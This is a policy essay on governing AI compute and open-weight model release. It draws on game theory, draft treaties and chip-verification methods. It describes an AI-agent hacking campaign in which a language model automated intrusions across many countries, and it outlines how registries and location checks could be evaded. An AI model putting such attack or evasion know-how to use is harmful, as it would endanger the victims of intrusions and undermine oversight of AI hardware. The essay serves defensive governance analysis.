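# Governing AI compute and model release when harmful uses need only local action

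## How AI harm can start in one place and spread everywhere

AI governance is the laws, agreements and company policies that determine who may build and use AI, and on what terms. Two of the main things it governs are compute and model release. Compute is the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Model release is a developer's decision about whether to offer a finished model to others, and in what form. A few countries produce most of the advanced chips, but a misused model can harm people in any country, so governments disagree about which of them should write the rules.

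Much of the disagreement is about one kind of case, in which a group downloads a published model, runs it on machines it owns or rents in one country, and uses it to break into computer systems in many others. A campaign in October 2026 came close to this. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) reports that a group with Chinese state backing, which the security company CrowdStrike tracks as Vapor Panda, targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, a European prime minister's office and American semiconductor and defence companies. The group used ARTEX, a program that connects a language model to hacking tools and splits an intrusion into tasks for several AI agents. Intruders typing by hand typically manage up to 40 commands an hour, and with ARTEX the rate could pass 1,500. It is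 less certain how many of the attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike's figure of about 140 compromised targets includes both confirmed break-ins and ones it holds at moderate confidence, and *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports confirmed activity after the break-in at nine organisations.

It is also unclear where the model ran. Vapor Panda relied mostly on DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes models and also runs them for users on its own servers. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*, the group may have saved money by running models on its own equipment. A smaller campaign, found by the security company Kaspersky, fits the pattern better. The attackers ran a language model on their own command server, and it planned their moves inside the networks of educational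 institutions in several African and Latin American countries. Help Net Security reports that they had the administrators' accounts three to four days after installing the agent.

Local-action harm is harm that one actor, working alone in one place, can cause to people in many countries. Carbon emissions also affect everyone, but the damage comes from millions of emitters combined, so a state that ignores a climate agreement makes it somewhat worse. With local-action harm, a state that shelters one capable attacker can be the source of all the damage. Other AI harms stay local. If a hospital buys a poor diagnostic model, its own patients suffer, and the country's regulator can deal with it without help from abroad.

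The phrase "without others' help" needs qualifying, because Vapor Panda built neither its model nor ARTEX. Other people built both and released them publicly, and could not take them back. ARTEX's developer closed the public copy of the code on 8 October after reports of abuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), and Vapor Panda began its campaign on 17 October. The group may already have had a copy, but it could still have obtained one after the closure, since copies went on circulating, as iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* notes. A single person can also carry out such attacks. CrowdStrike thought that one person in China was the likely source of separate ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions.

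### The chain from chip to harm

The chain starts with the design and manufacture of chips, which very few companies do. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, put Nvidia's share of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors at over 90%. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depended on a single Dutch supplier, ASML, for the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. (These figures date from 2024 or earlier, and the shares may have changed.) Manufacturers can refuse customers and governments can forbid sales, but control gets harder after delivery. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and a major Nvidia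 customer, helped provide restricted chips to China.

Buyers install the chips in data centres, and large data centres are hard to hide. An AI supercomputer of early 2024 held tens of thousands of chips and could draw as much power as tens of thousands of American households. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts in 2023. An owner might put one underground or inside another industrial site, though nobody had yet demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer. Satellite pictures show the building but not what the chips are doing, so a regulator has to ask the operator. The operator can also cut off a customer at any time.

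The next step is the training run, in which a developer adjusts a model on very large amounts of data until it performs well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes, and 10^26 is a common legal threshold. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice. Twenty thousand such chips together perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^26 in about 145 days. By Sastry and colleagues' count, only tens of organisations worked at the frontier of AI development in 2024. Stopping a run halfway costs money but does no other damage.

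Training produces a file of weights, the numbers that a model has learned, and whoever holds the file can run the model without the developer. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. At first only the developer has the file, and outsiders cannot see it. The developer can still contain the model by locking the file away or deleting it, unless a hacker or a disloyal employee has already made a copy.

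The developer's choice about release is the last point at which one decision covers everybody. With hosted access, users send their requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor them and cut them off. With an open-weight model, anyone may download, run and modify the weights. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American developer, that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Nobody can do the same to an open-weight model, because it cannot be recalled after release (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*).

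Hosted models can also be misused. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* includes cases in which attackers used ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude Code. But the developer of a hosted model can close an attacker's account once it notices the misuse. Chinese laboratories are now the default source of open model weights worldwide, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), so the decision to release often falls under Chinese law and outside the reach of American or European regulators.

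Running a trained model to get outputs is called inference, and running a single copy takes far less compute than training did. Sastry and colleagues estimate that it takes perhaps a few dozen chips. One intrusion in the Vapor Panda campaign consumed about 1.4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of input, iTnews reports. A language model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token. Assuming a model with 70 billion weights, the whole intrusion would need about 2 × 10^20 operations, which is one part in 500,000 of the 10^26 threshold. Eight of the chips in the training example would finish in under a day. A larger model or long inputs would raise this figure, and reusing earlier computation would lower it, but no plausible correction would bring it close to the threshold.

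Inference takes up most of the computing in some large businesses because they serve enormous numbers of users. Sastry and colleagues cite a figure from Amazon's cloud division, which put inference at 90% of its AI workload. An attacker runs a model only for its own use, so industry totals can be a misleading guide to how much inference computing it needs.

Hardware still limits who can run the largest models. According to *AI Goes Off the Grid* (2025), a review of AI on personal machines, the full DeepSeek-R1 model has to run on multiple servers in a data centre. Smaller models run on a laptop or desktop computer, and engineers can shrink them further by storing each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to four, for example, reduces a 140-gigabyte file to 35 gigabytes. The review estimated that in mid-2025, capabilities became available to run locally just a few months after they first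 appeared in frontier models. NDTV reported that security researchers had not yet recorded an incident with Kimi K3, a larger and more powerful Chinese model, and believe it costs too much for hackers to run.

By this stage, anyone with suitable hardware and a copy of the file could use the model to cause harm. If they rent the machines, the cloud company might notice and cut off their access. If they own the machines, no company can do that, and a police raid removes only one of an unknown number of copies. The activity becomes visible again only when the harm occurs, and then mostly to the victims. They can expel an intruder and change their passwords, but they cannot get stolen mail back. Most of them also live in countries that had no say over the chips, the training run or the release.

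### Why chips look controllable and published weights do not

Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute an appealing target for regulation. They rate both compute and the trained model on each property.

| Property | Meaning | Compute | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Outsiders can find it | High | Low |
| Excludability | A holder can keep others from using it | High | Medium |
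| Quantifiability | An inspector can measure how much there is | High | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | Few producers can make it | High | High |

The ratings for a trained model cover models in general, including those that a developer keeps to itself, so they are too generous for an open-weight model. Once a developer has published the weights, it can no longer exclude anyone, and the "medium" rating for excludability no longer applies. The "high" rating for concentration holds only in the sense that few organisations can train such a model, since anyone can make a copy that works as well as the original.

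Much of the difference between chips and files is that chips are what economists call rival goods, meaning that one person's use prevents another's. While one company is using a chip's computing power, nobody else can, but any number of people can use copies of the same file. An inspector can also count chips and look up their specifications, whereas nobody can count the copies of a file. The United States met this problem in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

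Sastry and colleagues therefore argue for acting early in the chain. They say rules on deployment alone cannot prevent the gravest harms, because regulators will not find every running copy and because some models may pose risks out of proportion to the scale or sensitivity of their tasks. This argument seems right for large general models but is weaker for small specialised ones. Evo, a model that generates DNA sequences, has only 7 billion weights, and according to *AI Goes Off the Grid* it can run on a high-end desktop computer with a consumer graphics card. A rule that starts at 10^26 operations, or one that relies on monitoring giant data centres, would miss a dangerous model of that size. Sastry and colleagues accept this, and name better algorithms and evasion as further weaknesses. They also warn about privacy and about giving too much power to whoever runs the controls. Controls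 on chips also affect a great many people who would never attack anyone.

### Who might set the rules

One of three possible institutional answers is a global regime, a set of common rules open to every state and usually administered by an international body. It could cover chips, but it is better suited to release rules, which govern whether, when and after what tests a developer may offer a model's weights or hosted access. A developer in any country can publish a model's weights to all the others, so a holdout (a state or developer that stays outside an agreement) can undo the restraint of those inside.

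A narrower regime admits only some states. It is usually a supplier club, a group that controls a needed input and sets conditions for access. For AI, the input would be advanced chips and the machines that make them, and the members would be the few states whose companies supply them.

A combination assigns different steps of the chain to different groups. For example, the chip-producing states might run the hardware controls while a much wider group agrees on release rules. Scholars of international relations call this arrangement a regime complex, meaning several partly overlapping agreements and bodies that govern one subject with no single authority over them.

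A fourth view rejects the assumption behind the other three, that someone can control these inputs well enough for the controls to be worthwhile. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, advises policymakers to keep both open and proprietary models available, so that defensive tools spread widely, and to abandon export controls that fail. Vapor Panda's campaign includes an example that supports this view. Help Net Security reports that the attackers targeted one Greek government body using authentication keys from a 2022 export, which the organisation had probably not replaced in the four years since. Replacing the keys would have closed that route, whatever model the attackers had and wherever they ran it.

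## Why one actor can be enough: the theory

Whether a regime needs every state to join depends on how much damage one absent state can do. A country that stays out of a campaign against smallpox can keep the disease alive for everybody, whereas one country outside a climate treaty can't undo the whole effort by itself. Economists explain the difference with the theory of public goods, which are benefits that everyone receives whether or not they contributed, and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. A stable climate and a world without smallpox are both public goods.

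### How separate efforts combine

The economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods by how the efforts of separate states combine to produce them, and four of his types are relevant to AI.

| Type | What settles the result | Familiar example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The largest contribution | Deflecting an asteroid | Inventing a reliable test for dangerous capabilities |
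| Aggregate effort | The sum of all contributions | Cutting carbon emissions | Reducing the number of smuggled chips |
| Weakest link | The smallest contribution | Eradicating smallpox | Chip suppliers refusing the same buyers |
| Mutual restraint | Whether anyone acts at all | Abstaining from nuclear tests | Developers withholding a dangerous model |

Suppose four states each put in nine units of effort and a fifth puts in two. The best effort is nine, the total is 38 and the weakest link is two. If the fifth state also puts in nine, the best effort stays the same and the total rises by less than a fifth, but the weakest link goes from two to nine. In a weakest-link problem, everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant, so extra work by the other four doesn't make anyone safer.

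Mutual restraint has the same feature but needs a different remedy. A poor country with smallpox may want to vaccinate its people but lack the money, so richer countries can solve the problem by paying for the vaccine. A developer about to publish a dangerous model needs no help to refrain, so others have to change its mind by offering it something or threatening it.

Release rules belong under mutual restraint, because one published file can supply everyone who wants it. Limits on compute are harder to classify. A smuggler with 1,000 of the chips in the earlier training example would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 operations, so a limit on large training runs can work despite substantial leakage and behaves like an aggregate effort. The same leakage would defeat a limit meant to stop people from running a finished model, since eight chips were enough for one intrusion. The few states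 that supply chips face a weakest-link problem among themselves, because a banned buyer needs only one willing supplier with enough chips to sell.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), apply a similar classification to work on AI safety. They put shared standards for assessing safety under aggregate effort, and warn that without them developers may move to places with lighter rules. They treat basic monitoring in every country that builds or uses AI as a weakest link, and a breakthrough in formal verification (proving mathematically that software behaves as intended) as a single best shot. They do not list mutual restraint. They mostly treat safety as something that companies and states supply too little of, because others share the benefit. That fits research and monitoring well, but a dangerous release happens because somebody does too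 much. They also warn of a political risk in calling AI safety a "global public good", since making it everyone's responsibility could make it harder to hold the few leading developers and states to account.

### Free riders and free drivers

Climate policy has to get states to make expensive emissions cuts. A cut might cost a country $10 billion and prevent $50 billion of damage worldwide, only $1 billion of it in that country. The country does better by leaving the cuts to others, which economists call free riding, and every other country can reason the same way. The incentives are reversed for model release, where a treaty has to stop developers from doing something cheap. Once a developer has paid for the training, publishing the weights costs it very little.

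Weitzman (2012), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, named this problem. A free driver is an actor that can act alone so cheaply that its choice determines the outcome for everyone. His example was geoengineering, putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Almost any determined country with a medium-sized economy could do this for roughly a few billion dollars a year, if nobody stopped it. Some countries would welcome the cooling, while others would suffer from changes in their weather. Weitzman coined the word "gob" for something that is good for some people and bad for others, depending on how much of it there is. Open-weight models fit this description, since the same file can help a hospital in one country and an extortionist in another.

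In Weitzman's model, each state has a preferred level of the gob. For AI, let the level be the capability of the strongest model that anyone may publish, on a scale from one to ten. Ten equally populous states prefer levels one, two, three and so on up to ten. Without an agreement, the most permissive state lets its developers publish at level ten, and the other nine have to accept the result.

Each state loses *a* for every step above its preferred level and *b* for every step below it. If the level rises by one step and a share *q* of the population wants the higher level, those people each gain *b* and the rest each lose *a*. The step is worth taking for the ten states as a group when *qb* is at least (1 − *q*)*a*, or equivalently when *q* is at least *a*/(*a* + *b*). Weitzman's remedy is to require a majority of this size for any increase.

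He proposed, "somewhat arbitrarily", that too much geoengineering is three times as bad as too little, which gives a voting threshold of three quarters. In the ten-state example, eight states favour going from level two to level three, which meets the threshold. Only seven favour going on to level four, so the level stops at three. This is also the level with the smallest total loss. With *b* equal to one, the ten states together lose 37 units at level three, 39 at level two or four, and 135 at level ten.

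If a wrong release causes nine times the loss of a wrong refusal, *a*/(*a* + *b*) is 9/10 and approval should need 90 per cent of the vote. Weitzman did not use this ratio, but his proof covers it. He shows that the total loss is lowest at the level where the share of people who do not want an increase first reaches *b*/(*a* + *b*), here one tenth. At any lower level, more than nine tenths want an increase, so a vote to raise it passes.

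The same rule lets a small minority lower the level. When the ratio is nine to one, a tenth of the votes is enough. This is a safeguard for geoengineering, because the particles fall out of the air within a year or two unless somebody replaces them. It is nearly useless for published weights, since a later vote can restrict new models but cannot recall those already published.

Weitzman imagined an assembly with votes in proportion to population, a court, and an executive to punish violations. He called the plan naive, noted that few international votes have ever been binding, and admitted that he had no good answer to why countries would give up their freedom to act. The ten-state example suggests a partial answer. When the level drops from ten to three, eight states gain a total of 108 units, while the two most permissive states lose only ten. The winners could compensate the losers and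 still be far better off, although paying states not to publish might encourage others to threaten to publish.

This calculation relies on Weitzman's assumption that *a* and *b* are the same for everyone, which is unlikely to hold for AI. A country with badly defended hospitals loses more from each step up, and a country with no AI developers of its own may lose more from each step down. When the stakes differ that much, voting no longer leads to the best level. A 90 per cent rule is therefore better seen as a rough expression of caution than as a calculated optimum.

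### Mistakes among people who mean well

Weitzman's states disagree because they want different things. One actor can also be enough when all of them want the same thing but one misjudges the facts. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. In one of its examples, probably only four governments knew the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s, and all four kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

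In the model, each of *n* agents estimates the value of an action as its true value plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose the action is harmful and each agent has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The most optimistic agent decides for everybody, and a larger group is likely to contain a more extreme optimist. In the paper's example, a single agent would go wrong about 16 per cent of the time, but with four agents the chance that at least one goes wrong is about half.

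If twenty developers could each publish a dangerous model, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to do so, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent. To reduce that to 5 per cent, every developer would have to cut its own error rate to about one in 400. If fifteen of the twenty join an agreement not to publish and all obey it, the chance that at least one of the other five publishes is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23 per cent. This large reduction seems to support a partial agreement.

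However, developers that refuse to join may be less careful. Suppose that the five holdouts each have a 15 per cent chance of wrongly publishing. Without an agreement, the risk is 1 − (0.95^15 × 0.85^5), or 79 per cent. Binding the fifteen careful developers reduces it only to 56 per cent. Binding the five careless ones instead would reduce it slightly more, to 54 per cent. An agreement that mainly attracts developers who were already cautious can therefore have many members and still leave most of the risk.

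In principle, a developer could correct for the curse by itself. If nobody else wants to publish, that is evidence that the developer has overestimated the benefit. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when the errors in the estimates vary about as much as the quantity being estimated, each of four agents should act only if its own estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. They doubt that many people can reason this way in practice, and a company that is losing customers to rivals has a further reason not to try.

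The other remedy is to let a group decide. A majority vote does well in the paper's simulations because it follows the middle estimate instead of the highest. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference could agree on guidelines the following February. A government could also decide for its own developers. But the paper points out that national law only moves the problem from developers to governments, because the country with the most favourable view of the action is the most likely to allow it. The same formula applies to twenty governments that each make their own release rules as to twenty developers.

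Supporters of a narrow regime and supporters of a global one also disagree about who should vote. Limiting the vote to those who could take the action makes the voters easy to identify. It also excludes people who will suffer the consequences, and those who could have built the technology but judged it too dangerous. But a state that intends to ignore the result arguably should not have a vote. Bostrom and colleagues present these arguments but do not resolve them.

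### From many users to a vulnerable world

After a developer has published a model, the same formula applies to the people who can run it. Suppose one person in a million would use it for mass harm. If a million people can run it, the chance that at least one uses it that way is 63 per cent. If ten million can, the chance is above 99.99 per cent, and dissuading half of the would-be attackers would still leave it above 99 per cent.

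Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) extends this sort of reasoning to civilisation as a whole. Bostrom begins by imagining that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but physicists did not know that in advance. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the most widely condemned acts, and the world has no dependable way to make states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake. Human motives also vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so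 greatly harmed them.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The cyberattacks described earlier are far less severe than this. A person can accept that harm from local action is a serious problem and still think the hypothesis is false.

He also describes vulnerabilities other than easy bombs. One arises when a few powerful states have strong incentives to strike first, and another when a great many people each do a little damage that adds up to a catastrophe. He argues that a general ability to survive such technologies requires policing good enough to stop almost any individual or small group before it acts, and global governance strong enough to hold states to an agreement when they badly want to break it. He thinks policing alone is not enough,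 because a state that controls everything inside its borders may itself be the danger.

The policing could be extremely intrusive. Bostrom describes a world in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behaviour and officers watch the recordings. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output, but he does not recommend it. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance or strong global governance, but warns readers not to infer that these drawbacks are small.

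Bostrom's conclusion concerns a general defence against whatever technology might appear. A narrower measure may be enough for a particular technology, so his argument does not by itself justify worldwide surveillance of computer users. He suggests, for instance, that a few closely monitored companies could synthesise DNA for customers, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. Hosted access to AI models is similar, but it protects people only while dangerous work depends on the provider, and Bostrom accepts that restricting materials fails once the ingredients are widely available. The case for surveillance is therefore weaker for models that need a data centre than for those that run on a laptop.

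### What the simple models leave out

The worked probabilities assume that developers make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful because they read the same research and run similar tests. If all twenty always reached the same judgement, the risk of a wrong release would be 5 per cent instead of 64. If they shared one judgement half of the time and judged separately the other half, it would be about 35 per cent. Shared judgement weakens the curse, but it also makes majority voting a less effective remedy. With independent errors, a majority of the twenty would wrongly approve a release less than once in a billion decisions. If they all trust the same faulty test, the majority is wrong as often as any single developer. A voting body would need evaluators who work separately, and adding members who rely on one laboratory's results would do little good.

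Both models also leave out the power of strong states over weak ones. Parson (2013), in *Climate Engineering in Global Climate Governance*, judged that other writers had overstated the risk of small states or private groups carrying out geoengineering alone, though some powerful states might be able to. It is easy to see why a small state would struggle. A cooling programme needs flights year after year, so a stronger country that objects has time to notice it and respond. (The rules that states have since tried to write for geoengineering come up later, with other regimes.)

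Deterrence is harder with model weights because a developer can upload them before any foreign government reacts. A threat therefore has to work in advance. It may still work against a small state whose companies depend on imported chips. But Chinese laboratories already supply much of the world's open-weight AI, and no coalition can punish China without significant harm to itself. For AI, Parson's judgement about powerful states matters more than the reassurance about small ones. In the earlier calculation, threats might lower a weak holdout's figure from 15 per cent to five but leave a strong holdout's unchanged.

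The curse can also block the release of a model that would have done more good than harm, because a single member can spoil an action that requires everyone's consent. Suppose that twenty members must all approve a beneficial release and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing. The chance that at least one blocks it is again 64 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues give the vetoes of the UN Security Council as an example. A regime that lets any one state forbid a release would therefore lead to too few releases instead of too many.

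History gives some support to those who worry about excessive caution. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay written in reply to Bostrom and colleagues, cites their concession that it is not at all clear that the world would have been better off if people had always deferred to the group. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone brought them closer to the right balance.

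The second reply is reasonable, but it makes the case for restraint depend on how much caution already exists, which varies by field. Past successes of unilateral publication are also weak evidence about AI models, because a magazine article cannot be run on a computer to attack hundreds of organisations.

The size of the required majority depends on the same judgement. If wrongly withholding a model does as much harm as wrongly releasing it, Weitzman's formula gives a simple majority. If wrongly withholding it does three times as much harm, a quarter of the votes should be enough to approve a release. Someone who believes that open models mainly help defenders could accept his proof and still want a low threshold. A 90 per cent rule makes sense only for models whose wrongful release would plausibly do nine times as much harm as wrongly withholding them, and a theorem cannot show which models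 those are.

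## The case for a global regime

Supporters of a global regime argue that rules protect nobody if they omit anyone able to train or publish a dangerous model. In the earlier example, binding fifteen careful developers still left a 56 per cent chance that one of five careless outsiders would publish such a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but left the rest of the world unrestricted, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. On these figures, "protects nobody" is too strong, because even temporary protection of two years would allow time to repair a lot of software.

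Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. They worry that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, could cause human extinction. Someone who worries about hacking can make the same argument about holdouts but can't always justify the same remedies. For example, bombing a data centre might be a proportionate response to a threat of extinction, but it would be grossly disproportionate to the theft of email.

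Supporters also argue that only a regime open to all states is legitimate enough to last. Every country where somebody might break the rules would need to supply customs officers to stop smuggled chips, inspectors inside data centres, and courts to punish developers. A government is unlikely to keep doing this for rules it had no part in writing. Open membership doesn't have to mean equal votes. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, suggests representing the whole world while giving permanent seats or extra power to the countries that lead in AI.

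### The agreement drafted at MIRI

The MIRI draft's central rule would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the common legal threshold. Developers had passed that level by 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, who would check that the code used only permitted techniques. Anyone could do smaller runs without approval.

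The draft also regulates where chips are, because a training limit is hard to enforce if people can assemble chips in secret. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because few individuals own that many, and partly because such a cluster would need two years to perform 10^24 operations. It could perform 10^22 in about a week. The treaty text gives states 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, but an appendix allows two years to find those of 16 to 100 chips, which is probably more realistic.

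Better algorithms would gradually make these limits less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations now would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and 16 unregistered chips could train it in a week. The draft therefore restricts research on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on training spread across many sites and on better AI chips. It exempts specific applications such as medical diagnosis. Governments would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

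Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so keeping track of the best-known researchers might be feasible. They accept that a few people working on a different approach with ordinary hardware would be much harder to catch. Most people would object to the plan's research restrictions first, but the arithmetic makes those restrictions difficult to drop.

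Joining would be voluntary only in a limited sense. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a state that stayed outside, and would need authorisation to sell it other advanced chips. That state could still rent computing power in member states, under monitoring. If it tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its systems, seize its chips or attack its data centres. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender its large clusters and chipmaking equipment.

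Any state could join the treaty, but few would have much say. An Executive Council would set policy by consensus, and its only initial members would be the United States and China. Either could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections. The council could invite other states to its discussions but could amend the treaty without their votes. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as reflecting who has power over AI, and expect the council to grow. It still fits badly with the argument from legitimacy, because most member states would live under rules written by two others.

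The draft does very little about models already published. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 limit, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using those with open weights. They would ban further training of existing models beyond 10^23 operations, which would prevent large improvements but not small adjustments. Running a model on a small cluster would stay unregulated, and eight chips were enough for the intrusion described earlier. Vapor Panda could therefore keep using the DeepSeek models it already had, even if every state fully complied with the agreement.

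### The Compute Pause Button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let an international authority halt large training runs. The proposal is closer to an engineering plan than a treaty. One author works at PauseAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence. PauseAI states on its page *Building the Pause Button* that nobody has such a button yet.

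The proposal doesn't fix a threshold, but mentions 10^25 FLOP as an initial ceiling found in other proposals. Experts would revise the figure as algorithms improve. Each chip would carry a licence for a limited number of operations, and would shut down or slow sharply once it had used them up, even without an internet connection. To shut chips down, the authority would stop renewing their licences.

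The plan would also create a global register of how many chips each factory makes and who buys them. Cloud companies would verify the identity and purpose of customers who want large amounts of computing power, much as banks vet their clients. Chip-producing countries would divide up annual production quotas, somewhat as OPEC does for oil. The quotas would need only a handful of states, though the plan as a whole is meant to be global.

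The proposal also includes "model locking", which comes closer to an enforceable release rule than anything else in either design. Chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and only authorised chips with the key could run the model. The developer could test the model but could not publish usable weights until an oversight body supplied the key. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that model locking is one to five years of research away. It would not stop a developer from misusing its own model. It also would not affect weights already published, because those files are unencrypted, and the proposal contains no other measure for them.

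Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty under which a pause would begin when AI safety institutes judge the risks unacceptable, rather than at a fixed number of operations. This avoids banning harmless large models, but a government that wanted to continue development would have a strong incentive to pressure its own institute.

### How inspectors would catch cheating

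Rivals would not sign either agreement without a way to verify compliance. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight verification proposals and divided the work into tracking new chips, finding existing ones and checking what monitored chips are doing. They describe one of the eight, a 2025 study by Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin School, as combining a chip registry, factory inspections, satellite surveillance, on-site inspectors, monitoring devices on and around the chips, and protection for whistleblowers. They found that most of the proposals are slight variants of the same approach.

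A registry would give every new chip an identity at the factory and record each sale and move until the chip reached a declared data centre. The concentrated supply chain helps, since only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. No international registry exists in 2026, so investigators have to trace chips through sales records and public documents. Epoch AI, a research institute, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large sites.

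A new registry would miss chips that have already been smuggled. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The registry would also miss consumer graphics cards, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis.

An owner could also move a chip after registering it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check a chip's location by timing its replies to a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem more distant, but can't make the signal go faster. The check fails if somebody copies the chip's secret key to a device elsewhere. The paper classes this method as novel, whereas video inspection of data centres is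 relatively established.

Undeclared clusters are harder to find. Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. Smaller ones look more like ordinary buildings and employ fewer people who might reveal them. How much these smaller clusters matter depends on the training limit. The times below use Scher and colleagues' assumption that a cluster achieves half its maximum speed, extended here to 10^26 operations.

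| Size of hidden cluster (H100s) | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | High |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 4 months | Probably high |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Probably low |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Low |

A treaty that banned runs above 10^26 could depend heavily on satellites, because a cluster too small to detect that way would need years to exceed the limit. But a thousand hidden chips could break a ban at 10^24 in under two weeks. The lower MIRI limit leaves a wider safety margin if everyone obeys it, but it is much harder to verify. Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that the search for hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as the limit falls.

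Inspectors can visit a site once somebody suspects it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to monitor sites continuously. The most demanding audits, which include destroying sample hardware to test it and watching for active deception, are not yet feasible. Under the MIRI draft, a state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each visit by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own soil, and the other would then have to rely on its spies.

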